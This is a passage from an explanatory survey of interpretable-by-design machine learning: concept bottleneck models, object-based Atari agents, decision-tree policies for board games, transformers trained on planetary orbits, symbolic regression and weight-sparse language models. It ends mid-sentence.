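Researchers could read the Sokoban agent's plans only after working out what its channels meant. A designer can avoid that step by making every decision depend on quantities that already have names, just as an additive model's predictions depend on the named columns of a medical table. A game screen has no such columns, so the agent must first compute the named quantities from the image.

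### Predicting the concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a general way to do this. Their model has the form

ŷ = f(g(x)),

where g turns the input x into a list of predicted concepts, and f predicts the answer from that list alone. For knee X-rays, the concepts are ten features that radiologists grade, such as bone spurs, and the answer is the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that value, and f will then recompute the grade.

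The two parts can learn separately, with f trained on the true concepts. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. Joint training minimises the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts, so the predicted concepts can differ slightly from their labels if that improves the answer.

| Model | X-ray grade, typical error | Bird species, share wrong |
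|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, separate training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network, concepts as extra targets | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on X-rays but made the bird models less accurate. The last row is the fairest comparison, because that network also learned from the concept labels. It treats them as additional prediction targets, as KataGo does with ownership. On birds it beat the best bottleneck by 3.7 percentage points, but correcting one of its concept predictions would not change its answer.

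When Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who corrected some of the concepts, the bottleneck models became much more accurate than the standard network. But the bird data were favourable for this test. Because the original labels were noisy, the researchers used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same attributes, which ties the concepts more closely to the species than they would be in most real data.

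### Objects and relations on the Atari screen

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied the idea to Atari video games. Their agents, called SCoBots, choose an action in three steps:

1. List the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, size, and current and previous position.
2. Use fixed formulas to compute relations, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or an object's speed.
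3. Pass these numbers to a decision tree, which selects the action.

The researchers train a small neural network for the third step and then train the tree to imitate it. Since the tree itself plays the game, its explanations are exact. In one position in a skiing game, for example, the agent steers right because its horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

The "guided" agents in the next table also had human help, as the researchers removed concepts they considered irrelevant and added rewards in some games. The deep agents are convolutional networks that read the screen directly, and their two columns refer to different versions of the Atari software.

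| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Deep agent, new version | Deep agent, old version | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 107 | 137 | 102 | 51 | 161 |
| Boxing | 97 | 69 | 90 | 100 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 20,182 |
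| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.3 |

On the new version, which SCoBots also used, the unguided SCoBot matched or beat the deep agent in eight of the nine games. But the deep agent may have been a weak baseline. The same kind of agent scored nearly 17 times as much in Kangaroo and five times as much in Asterix on the old version. The new version is harder because it randomly repeats the previous action a quarter of the time. The deep agents on the old version also trained with reward clipping, a standard step that limits the size of each reward, while those on the new version did not. All the agents trained for 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual amount. The scores show that an agent can learn useful play from named objects, but they don't show that it would match a fully trained deep agent.

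SCoBots also had an almost perfect list of objects, because the researchers read it from the game's memory instead of the screen. To imitate a real detector's errors, they hid 5% of objects and shifted the others by a few pixels. With these errors, agents that used a neural network for the third step got noticeably worse only in Kangaroo. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes a similar agent whose detector learns from the screen without labels.

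The relations matter more for trees than for neural networks. Without them, the tree-based agents did worse in six games and the neural agents in only one. A neural network can compute a distance from two positions, but a tree that checks one number at a time needs many splits to approximate it.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. When Delfosse and colleagues inspected the unguided agent's tree, they found that the agent positioned its paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This works because the opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a slight delay, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle have a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

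The researchers then made the opponent invisible, although it kept playing. Both the SCoBot and the deep agent fell to about the level of random play. Importance maps, a post-hoc method that highlights the parts of the screen that affect a decision, had not revealed this weakness. They marked both paddles and the ball, as expected of an agent that was playing properly.

The researchers repaired the SCoBot by removing the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. It scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could now also play against the invisible opponent. As with the rules about A, B and C, two explanations fitted the training data and a hard constraint eliminated the wrong one, but somebody had to read the tree first to know which constraint to add.

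A different assumption prevented the shortcut where listing the objects had failed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) kept a convolutional network but blacked out everything on the screen except the objects. Against a "lazy" opponent that stops moving after it returns the ball, the masked agent scored 20 out of 21. An agent with the full screen scored −4.4, and an agent with a list of object properties scored −21, the worst possible result. The researchers think locality helped, because the ball touches the agent's paddle while the opponent is on the far side of the screen. Their agent is more robust, but its decisions still come from a convolutional network that people cannot read directly. Masking also helped little when the rules of other games changed.

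*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 17 Atari games with changes that should make them no harder for people, such as stopping all the cars in a game about crossing a road. Every type of agent performed worse after the changes, though SCoBots' performance fell the least, by about 20%. The 128 people in a comparison study adapted much better than the agents. *JAXtari* (2026) provides fast, editable versions of Atari-style games for further tests of this kind.

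Named quantities also make it easier for designers to tell an agent what they want, though this is still not easy. In Kangaroo, agents earned more points by punching monkeys than by rescuing the captive young kangaroo. A reward for moving towards the young kangaroo led the guided agent to complete the level. In Skiing, the researchers first rewarded the agent for being close to both flags of a gate. The agent learned to stop between them, so the researchers added a reward for speed.

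### Concepts that carry extra information

Fixed formulas compute the numbers in a SCoBot, so each number measures what its name describes. When a network learns to predict concepts, this match is no longer certain, because most concept bottlenecks pass on each concept as a probability, which can encode more than whether the concept is present.

Suppose a model has to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Its only concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", and none of the images shows either digit. The correct value of both concepts is always no, so those values contain no information about the answer. But if the concept predictor g outputs 0.02 for even digits and 0.04 for odd ones, the classifier f can use the difference to predict the answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) uses this example to illustrate leakage, though the probabilities here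 are invented. Anyone inspecting the model would see two correct concepts and a correct answer, and could not tell from these that the answer didn't depend on what the concepts mean.

In formal terms, a concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where Ĉ is the predicted concept, C its true value, Y the answer, and I the amount of information that one quantity contains about another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes this from leakage between concepts, where one prediction contains extra information about another concept.

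One proposed remedy for leakage, listed in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), is to round every concept to 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts said nothing about the answer. A model using concept probabilities was still highly accurate, but rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, as it should. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, rounded concepts cannot leak if g learns them separately from the task. However, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* warns that leakage may occur with any form of concept.

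A low leakage score is not enough to make an explanation trustworthy. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, one of which scored 0.0017 for leakage about the task, against 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck, because it predicts the answer from the image and not from the concepts. Concept predictions can also be accurate for the wrong reasons. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) used post-hoc methods to see which parts of an image the concept predictions depended on, and found that these parts did not correspond to anything meaningful.

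### Incomplete lists of concepts

Preventing leakage reduces accuracy if the concepts leave out something the task requires. SCoBots have this problem in Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent moves through a maze but has no concept for the maze's walls. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) measured the loss of accuracy on the bird photographs by keeping only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model that also passed 500 unnamed numbers to its final layer identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts almost as well.

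Such a model could ignore its named concepts. To discourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a training loss that measures the error on the answer after all the concepts have been set to their true values. With this loss, an average of 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species were the same as in the strict model, compared with 2.01 without it. Two strict models with different random seeds shared an average of 4.45.

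This is good evidence that the named concepts kept their roles, but it doesn't show how much of a decision they explain, because 500 small weights can add up to a large effect. The extra 26 percentage points of accuracy must come from information outside the 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but points out that the strict model's explanation is no more complete and its answers are much worse.

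Unnamed information can also cause correct changes to make predictions worse. Suppose an X-ray model often misses bone spurs when a joint is narrow, and its unnamed numbers compensate by raising the grade. If a radiologist then marks the spur as present, the model counts it twice. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that a correct change can do arbitrarily large harm even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage. The added loss reduces the harm once someone has corrected every concept, but people would normally correct only a few, and in that case it does not reliably prevent harm.

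They therefore aim for

R(S ∪ {i}) ≤ R(S),

where R(S) is the expected error after a person has corrected the concepts in S, and i is one more concept. A second loss penalises the model whenever an additional correction increases the error. Training with both losses made harmful corrections much rarer and smaller, and the model stayed about as accurate.

### Small trees for 43 board games

Concept bottlenecks and SCoBots both need a person to supply the concepts, which is impractical for Ludii, a system with more than 1,000 games. *Spatial State-Action Features for General Games* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2022) instead describes moves by small patterns on the board around them, such as "this move completes or breaks a line of five black pieces". Training begins with simple patterns, such as a white stone on a neighbouring square, and combines them into larger ones. A move's score is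 the sum of the weights of the patterns that match it, and a softmax turns the scores into a policy. A few hundred games of self-play are enough to learn something useful, though not to play at a superhuman level.

A policy can have several hundred overlapping patterns, so its weights are hard to interpret one by one. Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games*, condensed such policies into decision trees for 43 games. Their trees evaluate one move at a time, because a tree that took a whole position as input would need a probability for every possible move at each endpoint, which in chess means thousands of numbers. Some trees output a raw score, and others indicate whether the move is likely to be in the best quarter, the middle half or the worst quarter. A third type outputs the move's probability divided by that of the best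 move, so a move with a probability of 10% gets 0.25 if the best move has 40%.

The formats that are easier to read generally played somewhat worse, but the differences among these three were small. How the original policy had been trained mattered more. In the 30 larger games, some single-question trees made from policies trained to play well without search played about as well as ten-level trees made from policies trained to imitate a search.

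The researchers also used the trees to guide a search and tested it against an unguided search, giving each side one second per move. Searches guided by three-level trees that output raw scores won 70% of matches on average, compared with 59% for ten-level trees and 58% for the full policy. The smaller trees probably did better because checking fewer patterns leaves more time for search. The median win rate across games was 69% for both the three-level trees and the full policy, so the small trees' higher average came mainly from avoiding very poor results in some games.

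Soemers and colleagues then examined the trees for two games by hand. Two of the noughts and crosses trees contained sensible advice for a beginner. The advice in one single-question tree was to block two opposing marks in a row, and in another it was to play a pattern that in practice means taking the centre.

The results for Hex, in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, were mixed. The first test in one tree identified moves that block a future link between two opposing pieces, a known tactic. The tree gave matching moves a 22% chance of being best and all others 1%. Another tree discouraged moves near the opponent's edges, but it rated nearly all moves as average whether they matched or not. A third discouraged a pattern, and the researchers could not identify why. They suspect that the rule reflects the weak play of the agents in training, so it may be easy to read but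 teach people nothing true about Hex.

### Chess tactics as logical rules

In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) express tactics as logical rules, each with conditions and a suggested move. For instance, if a piece can move to a square from which it attacks both the king and another piece, the fork rule suggests that move. The researchers adapted seven rules from PAL, a 1992 program that learns from labelled examples, and they call their work preliminary.

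The paper applied the rules to 325,830 positions from online games and measured how much worse an engine rated each suggested move than the engine's own best move. The two engines were Stockfish and an early version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1100, roughly beginners. Both looked only one move ahead.

| Rule | Positions where it applies | Gap by Stockfish | Gap by Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
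| Threat | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Discovered check | about 0% | 339 | 18.6 |
| Discovered threat | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Skewer | 22% | 748 | 5.4 |
| Pin | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Random moves | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

Krishnan and Martens conclude that the rules play like a beginner, because five of the seven have a smaller gap than random moves by Maia's ratings. By Stockfish's ratings, all seven do worse than random moves. That comparison may be too harsh, because they tested each rule only where it applied, and mistakes may matter more in positions that allow a fork or a check. Still, agreement with a weak engine is poor evidence of good moves, and they had planned but not run a test of whether the rules win games. A rule such as "fork whenever you can" is easy to understand, but it leaves out most of what decides whether a fork works.

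### Trees and programs that grow too large

Adding conditions would make such rules more accurate but harder to follow. Each decision in a tree with d levels depends on at most d conditions, but the whole tree can contain 2ᵈ − 1, which is 31 for five levels and 1,023 for ten. A person may therefore easily follow one decision without understanding the policy as a whole.

Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming* when they moved from noughts and crosses to Connect 4. They evolved small programs that compare squares on the board, then trained a tree to predict another agent's moves from the programs' results. Noughts and crosses needed 21 programs, which could explain individual moves in a few steps. Connect 4 needed 379, and the researchers called the tree "too large and incomprehensible".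 This was their own judgement, and neither they nor Soemers and colleagues tested whether players understood the trees.

Many of the Connect 4 programs looked at only one or two squares, so the tree had to combine a great many of them. Eberhardinger and colleagues propose adding operations such as counting pieces, and building in the rules of the game. Distances similarly made SCoBots' trees more effective. Eberhardinger and colleagues also mention work in which language models write and improve whole programs that serve as policies for video games or evaluate positions in board games. A program may stay shorter than a tree because it can define a useful concept once and reuse it, which a tree cannot. People would still have to check that the program's functions do what their names suggest.

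## Predicting planets: which assumptions lead a transformer to Newton's law

Physicists agree on why planets move as they do, so researchers can train a model on planetary orbits and check whether it has learned the correct explanation. Hex doesn't allow as clear a check, because players can disagree about what makes a good move.

Physics offers two descriptions of a single planet's path. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between the two bodies,

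F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model could use either description to predict a planet's next position. It could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, or it could work out how the force bends the path. The predictions are the same for one planet and one star, but only the force also explains systems in which several bodies pull on each other.

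### A transformer that predicts orbits but not forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had one star and up to ten planets, and the input listed their positions at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers divided each axis into 7,000 bins and trained the network to predict the next position. Its mean squared errors were far below those of two simple methods:

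| Method | 1 step ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average position on the orbit | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| Last known position | 0.00012 | 0.040 |
| Transformer | 0.00000002 | 0.00004 |

They then fine-tuned the network, meaning that they continued its training on a new task, to predict the strength of the force on a planet. To see what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five random samples of predictions, with m₁ as the planet's mass and m₂ as the star's:

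| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three omit the distance. The search can find the correct law, as it did in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method that knew the true masses, positions and velocities.

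Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set. The formulas probably differ because no short formula fits the network's predictions, so the search returns a different poor fit each time.

### Testing what a model assumes

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. Despite its name, it does not read a network's activations. It gives the model a little new data and looks at how the model fills in the rest. As with the rules about A, B and C, the data leave many answers open, so the model's choice reveals its assumptions. For orbits, the test works as follows:

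1. Describe each planet's situation by the six numbers that matter in Newtonian mechanics: two masses, two coordinates of relative position and two of relative velocity. These make up the state.
2. Invent a quantity that is a weighted sum of the six numbers, and calculate it for 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on those examples, and record its predictions for other orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 different invented quantities.
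5. For each pair of inputs x and x′, calculate how differently the fine-tuned copies treat them, d(x, x′) = average of [m(x) − m(x′)]², where m(x) is a copy's prediction for x.
6. Compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the six numbers directly.

A model that relies on Newtonian mechanics should make similar predictions for inputs with similar states, whatever invented quantity it is predicting. The transformer often failed to do this even when the states were very similar, and it often made similar predictions for very different states. It also did poorly after training on simpler two-body systems.

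A parallel experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues took networks that predict moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. Training on the next move does little to make a network distinguish two boards with the same legal moves. Similarly, training on the next position may do little to make a network represent force if it can predict the orbit in another way.

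### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the test itself destroys what it is looking for. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, so a failure afterwards may not reflect what the network knew before. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of predicting force on 50 test sets outside the training range:

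| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

After full fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed most carried less information about speed and distance. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. The narrow data may explain the poor force predictions for our own solar system, but it does not explain the five strange formulas, which came from systems with stars of between 0.5 and 5 solar masses.

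The probe shows that the original network contained much of the information needed to calculate force, but not that the network used it. Symbolic regression on the probe's output gave only partial support for Newton's law, because the best formula had an extra sine term alongside the 1/r² term, and other candidates from the same search had no 1/r² term. The two studies are compatible if force is fairly easy to extract from the network but the network does not use it when learning something new.

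### Smooth space and stable predictions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the transformer's design and tested three changes. The first concerns the bins, each of which is a token that starts with a random vector. The vectors of neighbouring bins are therefore initially no more alike than those of bins at opposite ends of the axis. Chessformer also has to learn how its tokens relate, but it has only 64 squares, compared with 7,000 bins on each axis here.

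Liu and colleagues tested how well training had put the bins in order by looking for a direction in the vectors from Vafa and colleagues' network that matched the true coordinates. The best fit had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. On an axis from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is Earth's distance from the sun), this means a typical error of about 11 units, which is more than Saturn's distance from the sun.

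Liu and colleagues call this poor map a "deal breaker" because calculating a force requires an accurate distance. The term is probably too strong, since the network predicted positions very accurately, so its later layers must have recovered much of the detail that the linear fit misses.

Smaller experiments with one-dimensional waves show how the number of bins affects the map. For V bins and D training tokens, the share of variation that the map failed to capture was approximately

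1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins multiplies this share by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. The formula comes from small models, and the benefit of more data levelled off in larger ones. Using fewer bins helps much more but makes the predictions coarser.

Continuous coordinates avoid the problem. If the network receives x and y as ordinary numbers, nearby points have similar inputs from the start, which builds in spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates but found that bins worked better.

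Liu and colleagues traced that result to the build-up of errors. When a network generates an orbit, it uses its own predictions as input for later ones. Bins limit the build-up by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values, but continuous predictions can drift without bound. In one example, small early errors grew until the predicted path bore no resemblance to the true orbit.

The remedy, their second change, was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the target exact:

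loss = Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)|².

Here rᵢ is the planet's position at step i, f is the network, each εᵢ is random noise and σ sets its size. The network has to predict the correct next position from slightly wrong earlier ones, as it will when it generates an orbit. A noise level of 0.1 worked best in their example, since less noise did not stop the errors and more noise obscured the signal. When the noise level and the number of bins were both tuned, continuous coordinates gave lower errors than bins at every amount of training data. Without noise, bins could still give lower errors when data were plentiful, which fits what Vafa and colleagues had found.

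### Why two past positions are enough

The third change limits how far back the network can look. Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration, which is the second derivative of its position. With the sun fixed at the origin, the equation is

a = d²r/dt² = −GM r/|r|³,

where r is now the vector from the sun to the planet and M is the sun's mass. For a short time step Δt, the positions one step ahead and one step back are

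r(t + Δt) = r(t) + vΔt + ½aΔt² + …
r(t − Δt) = r(t) − vΔt + ½aΔt² − …

Adding the two equations cancels the velocity v and leaves

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt².

The acceleration depends only on the current position, so the current and previous positions are enough to predict the next one. A single position is not enough because it does not show which way the planet is moving.

For example, in a circular orbit with GM = 1, radius 1 and Δt = 0.2, a planet now at (1, 0) was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step earlier. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity adds −0.04 to the first coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true next position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

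The formula is much less accurate close to the sun, where the force changes a lot within one step. Two positions usually still contain enough information there, but the network has to learn a more complicated calculation.

The derivation also requires GM to be known. Liu and colleagues set it to 1 for every orbit, whereas the stars in Vafa and colleagues' data had different masses. If the mass is unknown, the prediction requires a third past position, because three positions determine the acceleration and therefore the star's mass. A window of two positions would have been too short for the original problem, so Liu and colleagues solved an easier version of it.

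### Ellipses from long windows and forces from short ones

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different window lengths and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. One set contained the size and components of the force. The other described the ellipse by its two half-widths and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun. For each quantity, they took the best R² from any layer:

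| Probe target | Window of 2 positions | Window of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

As the window grew, the probes recovered the force less accurately and the ellipse more accurately. Two positions determine both the force and the ellipse when GM is known, so the difference must come from what the networks calculate, not from missing information. Even so, an R² of 0.9 is high, so each network also contains a good approximation of the other description. As with Internò and colleagues' probe, these results do not show that either network uses what the probes found.

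Longer windows gave lower errors, so the network with the more Newtonian internals predicted less accurately. Liu and colleagues attribute this to noise. If each of two positions has an independent error of size σ, the expression 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) has an error of √5σ, or about 2.2σ. A network that sees 100 positions can average out much of the error. At a distance of 1 from the sun, gravity moves the next position by 0.04, less than half the noise level of 0.1 that worked best in training.

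The first two changes improved prediction and gave the network a usable map of space. The third, a short window, made the force easier to find but reduced accuracy. It is also a hard constraint, unlike smoothness.

### Turning messages into formulas

*Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) had already shown how to extract a formula without specifying the force law in advance. It used a graph network, which calculates a message between each pair of bodies, adds up the messages each body receives, and uses the total to predict its acceleration. Physicists similarly add the forces from every other body to calculate the net force on one.

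The network is still free to send messages that look nothing like forces. With 100 numbers per message, it has many ways to encode the same information. Cranmer and colleagues therefore limited the messages, either by allowing only as many numbers as the space has dimensions or by adding a penalty that pushes unnecessary numbers towards zero. They then measured how well the true forces accounted for the messages:

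| Force | 100 numbers | Two or three numbers | 100 numbers with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/r², two dimensions | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| 1/r², three dimensions | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| Springs, two dimensions | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges, two dimensions | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

The limit works because messages have to add up the way forces do. Suppose a force F produces the message h(F), and the network can recover the net force only from the sum of the messages. Then h(F₁ + F₂) must equal h(F₁) + h(F₂), apart from constants, and a continuous function with this property is linear. So the message can be a rotated or stretched version of the force, but not an arbitrary code for it.

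The hard limit made the messages readable in every system, but with limited training time, those networks predicted less accurately than networks with the penalty. The penalty gave the best predictions in most cases and usually made the messages readable too, although it failed badly on electric charges.

Symbolic regression could then search for a formula for the message alone. For gravity in three dimensions, one number in the message was approximately

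(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) m₂/r³,

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the bodies along two axes and m₂ is the mass of the other body. Dividing Δx by r gives a direction, which leaves m₂/r², so this is Newton's law seen along a tilted axis. The body's own mass is missing because it cancels when force is converted to acceleration.

Separating the network into parts also makes the search feasible. If a law combines two functions and each has a billion candidates, a direct search has to cover 10¹⁸ combinations, but searching for each function separately covers only two billion candidates. The search sometimes failed, especially when the messages had not become compact.

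### From simulations to the real solar system

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to 30 years of positions for the sun, the planets and their larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They built two of Newton's laws of motion into the network. The messages between any two bodies are equal and opposite, and the network divides the sum of the messages each body receives by an adjustable number that acts as its mass. They did not give the network the masses or the law of gravitation.

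The extracted formula was Newton's law. The network's learned masses were off by about 9% on average. When the researchers replaced its message function with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from. Here the explanation improved performance because the formula happened to be exact and so did not carry over the network's small errors.

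*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) removes the need to know the right message size by pruning message components during training. This method recovered the correct formulas for electric charges, springs and two repulsive forces.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) returned to transformers that predict positions in bins. Much as KataGo learns to predict ownership, they trained the network to also predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error in position from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units.

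Another version used the distances and relative motion between bodies to guide the predictions. This reduced the average error from 0.20 to 0.06 over three runs, but the angular momentum of the predicted orbits drifted more than before, so better forecasts were not always more physical. Force was still hard to learn from a few examples. On a scale where 1 means that every predicted force points in the right direction, the best version scored 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain transformer.

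### What the researchers already knew

One objection is that all these researchers knew the law when they chose their assumptions. Lemos and colleagues accept that their result depended on prior knowledge, and they hold that some assumptions are unavoidable. Mitchell holds this too, as do Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* But some assumptions contain more of the answer than others, and a method is more useful for discovery if its assumptions contain less of it.

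The objection is strongest against the short window. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew the equation was second-order, and looked for force because they knew it mattered. Someone who did not know the law and chose the window by prediction error would have picked a long one and found ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would do better in situations unlike its training data. If so, testing models in such situations could guide the choice instead, but they did not run that test. In their favour, second-order equations describe springs and pendulums as well as gravity, so a physicist could reasonably assume one before knowing how the force depends on distance.

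The graph networks had built-in assumptions that bodies interact in pairs and that the effects add up. These assumptions are substantial, but they do not determine the force law. The same design produced correct formulas for springs, for gravity and for a force that vanishes below a certain distance, so the choice between them must have come from the data.

Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known formula. They used a simulation of the universe to predict how much matter surrounds a halo (a clump of dark matter) from the halos near it. The extracted formula adds up contributions from neighbouring halos, with heavier and closer halos counting for more. Its average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists had designed by hand.

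To test the method outside its training range, the researchers trained a network without the densest fifth of the halos and again extracted a formula, which had the same form as before. On the excluded halos, the network's error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089, although the network had been more accurate on the training data. The formula was therefore more reliable in new conditions, as well as easier to read. However, there is no known law to compare it with, and Cranmer and colleagues could not yet explain all its terms. Like Kepler's ellipses, it may summarize the pattern accurately without describing the mechanism behind it.

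## Language models trained to have few connections

A chess network can copy the layout of the board, but text has no such layout. A more general assumption is that each part of a model should connect to only a few others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models at OpenAI under this constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). The constraint was meant to make the models interpretable, but they needed much more compute than ordinary models of similar ability.

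### One weight in a thousand

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost none of the weights are zero. If the residual stream has 2,048 numbers, or channels, for each token, an MLP neuron reads from all 2,048 and writes to all 2,048, which gives it 4,096 connections. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the neuron has about four connections, and a person can look at each of them.

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and repeated two operations at every training step:

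1. Update the weights in the usual way.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries furthest from zero and set the rest to zero.

The researchers began with a dense network and lowered the share of weights they kept, setting the rest to zero, usually over the first half of training. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it large enough to displace another. The number of connections is a hard constraint, but which connections survive depends on training. They also tried penalising an estimate of the number of non-zero weights. In a small test, this gave slightly higher losses than the hard constraint at every level of sparsity.

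Limiting the number of connections discourages superposition. A neuron with four connections cannot spread a concept over hundreds of channels, and a model with few weights is less likely to use several neurons where one is enough.

### Circuit size as a measure

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task.

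A circuit here consists of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. The search learns an on/off switch for every node by minimising

task loss + k × (number of nodes kept),

where k sets the price of a node. Nodes that are switched off stay at their average value over the training data. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. The final measure is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks.

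By this measure, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. When the researchers instead switched off the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task collapsed.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that small circuits are not always easy to understand. A node may carry information in how strongly it is active as well as in whether it is active, so they tested how well the circuits worked when each node could take only two values. The results were noisy, but sparser weights generally made this simplification more harmful, even though they made the circuits smaller. The same change to a model can therefore improve one reasonable measure of readability and worsen another.

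### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. For code that begins `print('hello`, it works as follows:

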